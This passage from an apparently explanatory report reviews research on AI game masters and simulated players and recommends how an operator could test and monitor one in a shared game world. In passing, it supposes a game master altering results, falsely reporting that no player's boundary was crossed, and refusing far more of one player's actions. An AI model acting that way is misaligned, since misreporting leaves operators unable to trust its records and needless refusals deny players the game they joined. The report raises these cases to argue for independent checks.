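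Zhu and Ontañón also object that comparing whole systems doesn't show which part failed. If Eli is unhappy, the game master may have misjudged his tastes, or it may have judged them correctly and favoured the other players anyway. The operator can find out which by recording the rating the game master predicts Eli will give each scene, then asking him for his rating afterwards. If it predicts an 8 and Eli gives a 2, it has misjudged his tastes, but if it correctly predicts a 2 five weeks in a row, the fault is in how it shares out scenes.

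### Simulated players

Language models can play thousands of game sessions overnight, which would solve the shortage of players if they behaved like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users as they worked through the same 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas a person would have objected.

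On the study's index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the scale. A simulated Ana might calmly accept a ruling that would make the real Ana log off. Newer models might do better, but more capable models weren't reliably more lifelike in this study.

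Results also depend on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) biased simulated users toward one agent by making them give it kinder feedback. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, and none of four existing sets of checks for simulators detected it. Code should therefore score the tests wherever possible, and the simulated players should run on several models from different developers.

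Small studies with games are more encouraging. *RuleSmith* (2026) had AI players balance a strategy game between two factions, and four of the researchers then played 60 games of it. One side won 32 and the other 28. That is consistent with a fair game, but also with a true win rate for the first side of anywhere from about 41% to 66%, and the paper acknowledges that 60 games are too few to tell. *MeepleLM* (2026) imitates different kinds of board-game player to give designers feedback, and ten people judged it in a blind test.

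Simulated players are most useful for finding faults that don't depend on anyone's feelings. Two of them can grab the same sword 10,000 times while code counts how often it ends up in two places. They can also try all night to uncover Eli's secret. But developers have to ask Eli himself whether he is enjoying the game.

### Concordia and its Dungeons & Dragons study

Google DeepMind's Concordia is a free software library for simulations in which language models play the people, called actors. An AI game master, modelled on the one in tabletop games, runs each simulation.

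*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which actors and the game master are both built from interchangeable components, such as a memory or a planner. Each component can combine ordinary code with calls to a language model, so a designer can fix some rules in code and leave others to the model. Actors can take turns, act all at once or act whenever they like. The last option comes closest to a persistent world.

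The interchangeable parts partly address Zhu and Ontañón's objection, because a tester can replace the memory alone and see whether the fault disappears. Vezhnevets and colleagues also distinguish three purposes for a simulation: comparing AI systems fairly, telling a good story and modelling the real world. They argue that no single scenario can serve all three equally well. For example, a game master that changes results to improve a scene makes comparisons between AI systems less fair.

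*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses Concordia in the strict way to simulate psychology experiments. The actors can say anything, but the game master keeps the results within the experiment's procedure.

Such studies use the game master to test the actors, but an operator needs to test the game master. It should run its own game master with simulated players who have fixed habits, such as one who argues and one who rarely speaks, and have separate code record the results. If the game master recorded them itself, it could forget Dara's line and then report that nobody had crossed it.

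Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara (2025), in *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting*, used Concordia to develop AI players that could stand in for absent people. Three of these players, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, played with an AI game master. In one story, a brewer asked them to clear rats from a cellar, and in the other, a magical walrus asked them to find her missing child, an otter. The researchers ran four experiments of ten runs each, with each run limited to 30 minutes. They labelled the players' actions by hand for whether each one fitted the story, moved the task forward and involved working together.

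The first runs used a single block of instructions and gave each player a separate goal. The researchers then revised the instructions after each run, set a common goal and divided the information between the players and the game master. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, actions that fitted the story rose from about 3 per run to 6 for one player, from 1.5 to 4 for another and from nearly zero to 7 for the third. Collaboration and progress also increased.

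Part of this is unsurprising, since the revised instructions told the players to collaborate. The researchers also changed the game master's instructions at the same time, so the study can't show which change helped. The test included no combat and no human players. Joshi and colleagues call their results preliminary and warn that when one AI player invents a false detail, the others may agree with it and take the game off course. For an operator, the main limit is that the researchers graded the players but did not assess whether the game master treated the three of them fairly.

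### Studies with real groups

Recent studies with human players have mostly not tested AI game masters in persistent worlds shared by many players. *Prompting Destiny* (2026) built an AI-run game world that several people could enter together, but tested it with one person at a time. *RPGBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for AI game engines, also assumes a single player. Berlaimont and colleagues tested only short adventures.

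In studies with real groups of players, a person usually runs the game. *CALYPSO* (2023) involved 71 players, but its AI only assisted human game masters. *Co-Creativity at the Table* (2026) analyses a podcast whose game master used ChatGPT, under the name Alex, as an assistant. Alex often proposed things that the rules didn't cover or that would have unbalanced the game, and the human game master corrected them. A shared world without a human game master would need code to catch the same mistakes.

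A framework from UC San Diego comes closer, with one game master and four heroes. According to Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?*, a person or a model can fill any of the five roles. An AI could therefore run a game for four people, though the study's purpose was to test how well models plan and cooperate over long periods.

None of these studies followed a group of people under an AI game master for months, so an operator will have to run its own pilot. A pilot with twenty parties over eight weeks couldn't detect small differences, but it could reveal a player like Eli, whose score falls from 6 to 1. The operator should recruit some quiet players and some who write in a second language, and interview everyone who leaves.

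### Watching the live world

The operator should rerun the test plan before every change to the model or its instructions, and log which version produced each ruling. If the game master suddenly refuses far more of Eli's actions on Tuesday, staff can look up what changed on Monday.

People should also review a random sample of 300 rulings each week, which takes ten hours at two minutes per ruling. If they find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Reviewers should decide each case before they see the game master's ruling, so that its reasoning doesn't sway them.

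A random sample can still miss some players. Even if all 200 players were equally active, each would have a 22% chance of having no rulings in the sample, and a quiet player's chance is higher. Reviewers should add one ruling for each player the sample missed, about 45 in total.

The operator needs to be able to correct mistakes after finding them. For every change to the world, the log should keep the old value, the new value and the ruling behind it, and link the change to later ones that depended on it. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the bridge burned because the game master misread a die. If nobody has acted on the loss, code can restore the bridge. If Finn has since bought a ferry, the game master can have masons rebuild the bridge over a week, and the operator can refund Finn the price of the ferry. Staff should practice such corrections every month on a copy of the world and time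 them.

Some mistakes can't be undone by restoring an old value. If the game master shows Ana the letters, she can't unread them. The operator can switch back to the previous version of the model that day and tell Eli exactly what Ana saw so that he can change his plans before Friday.
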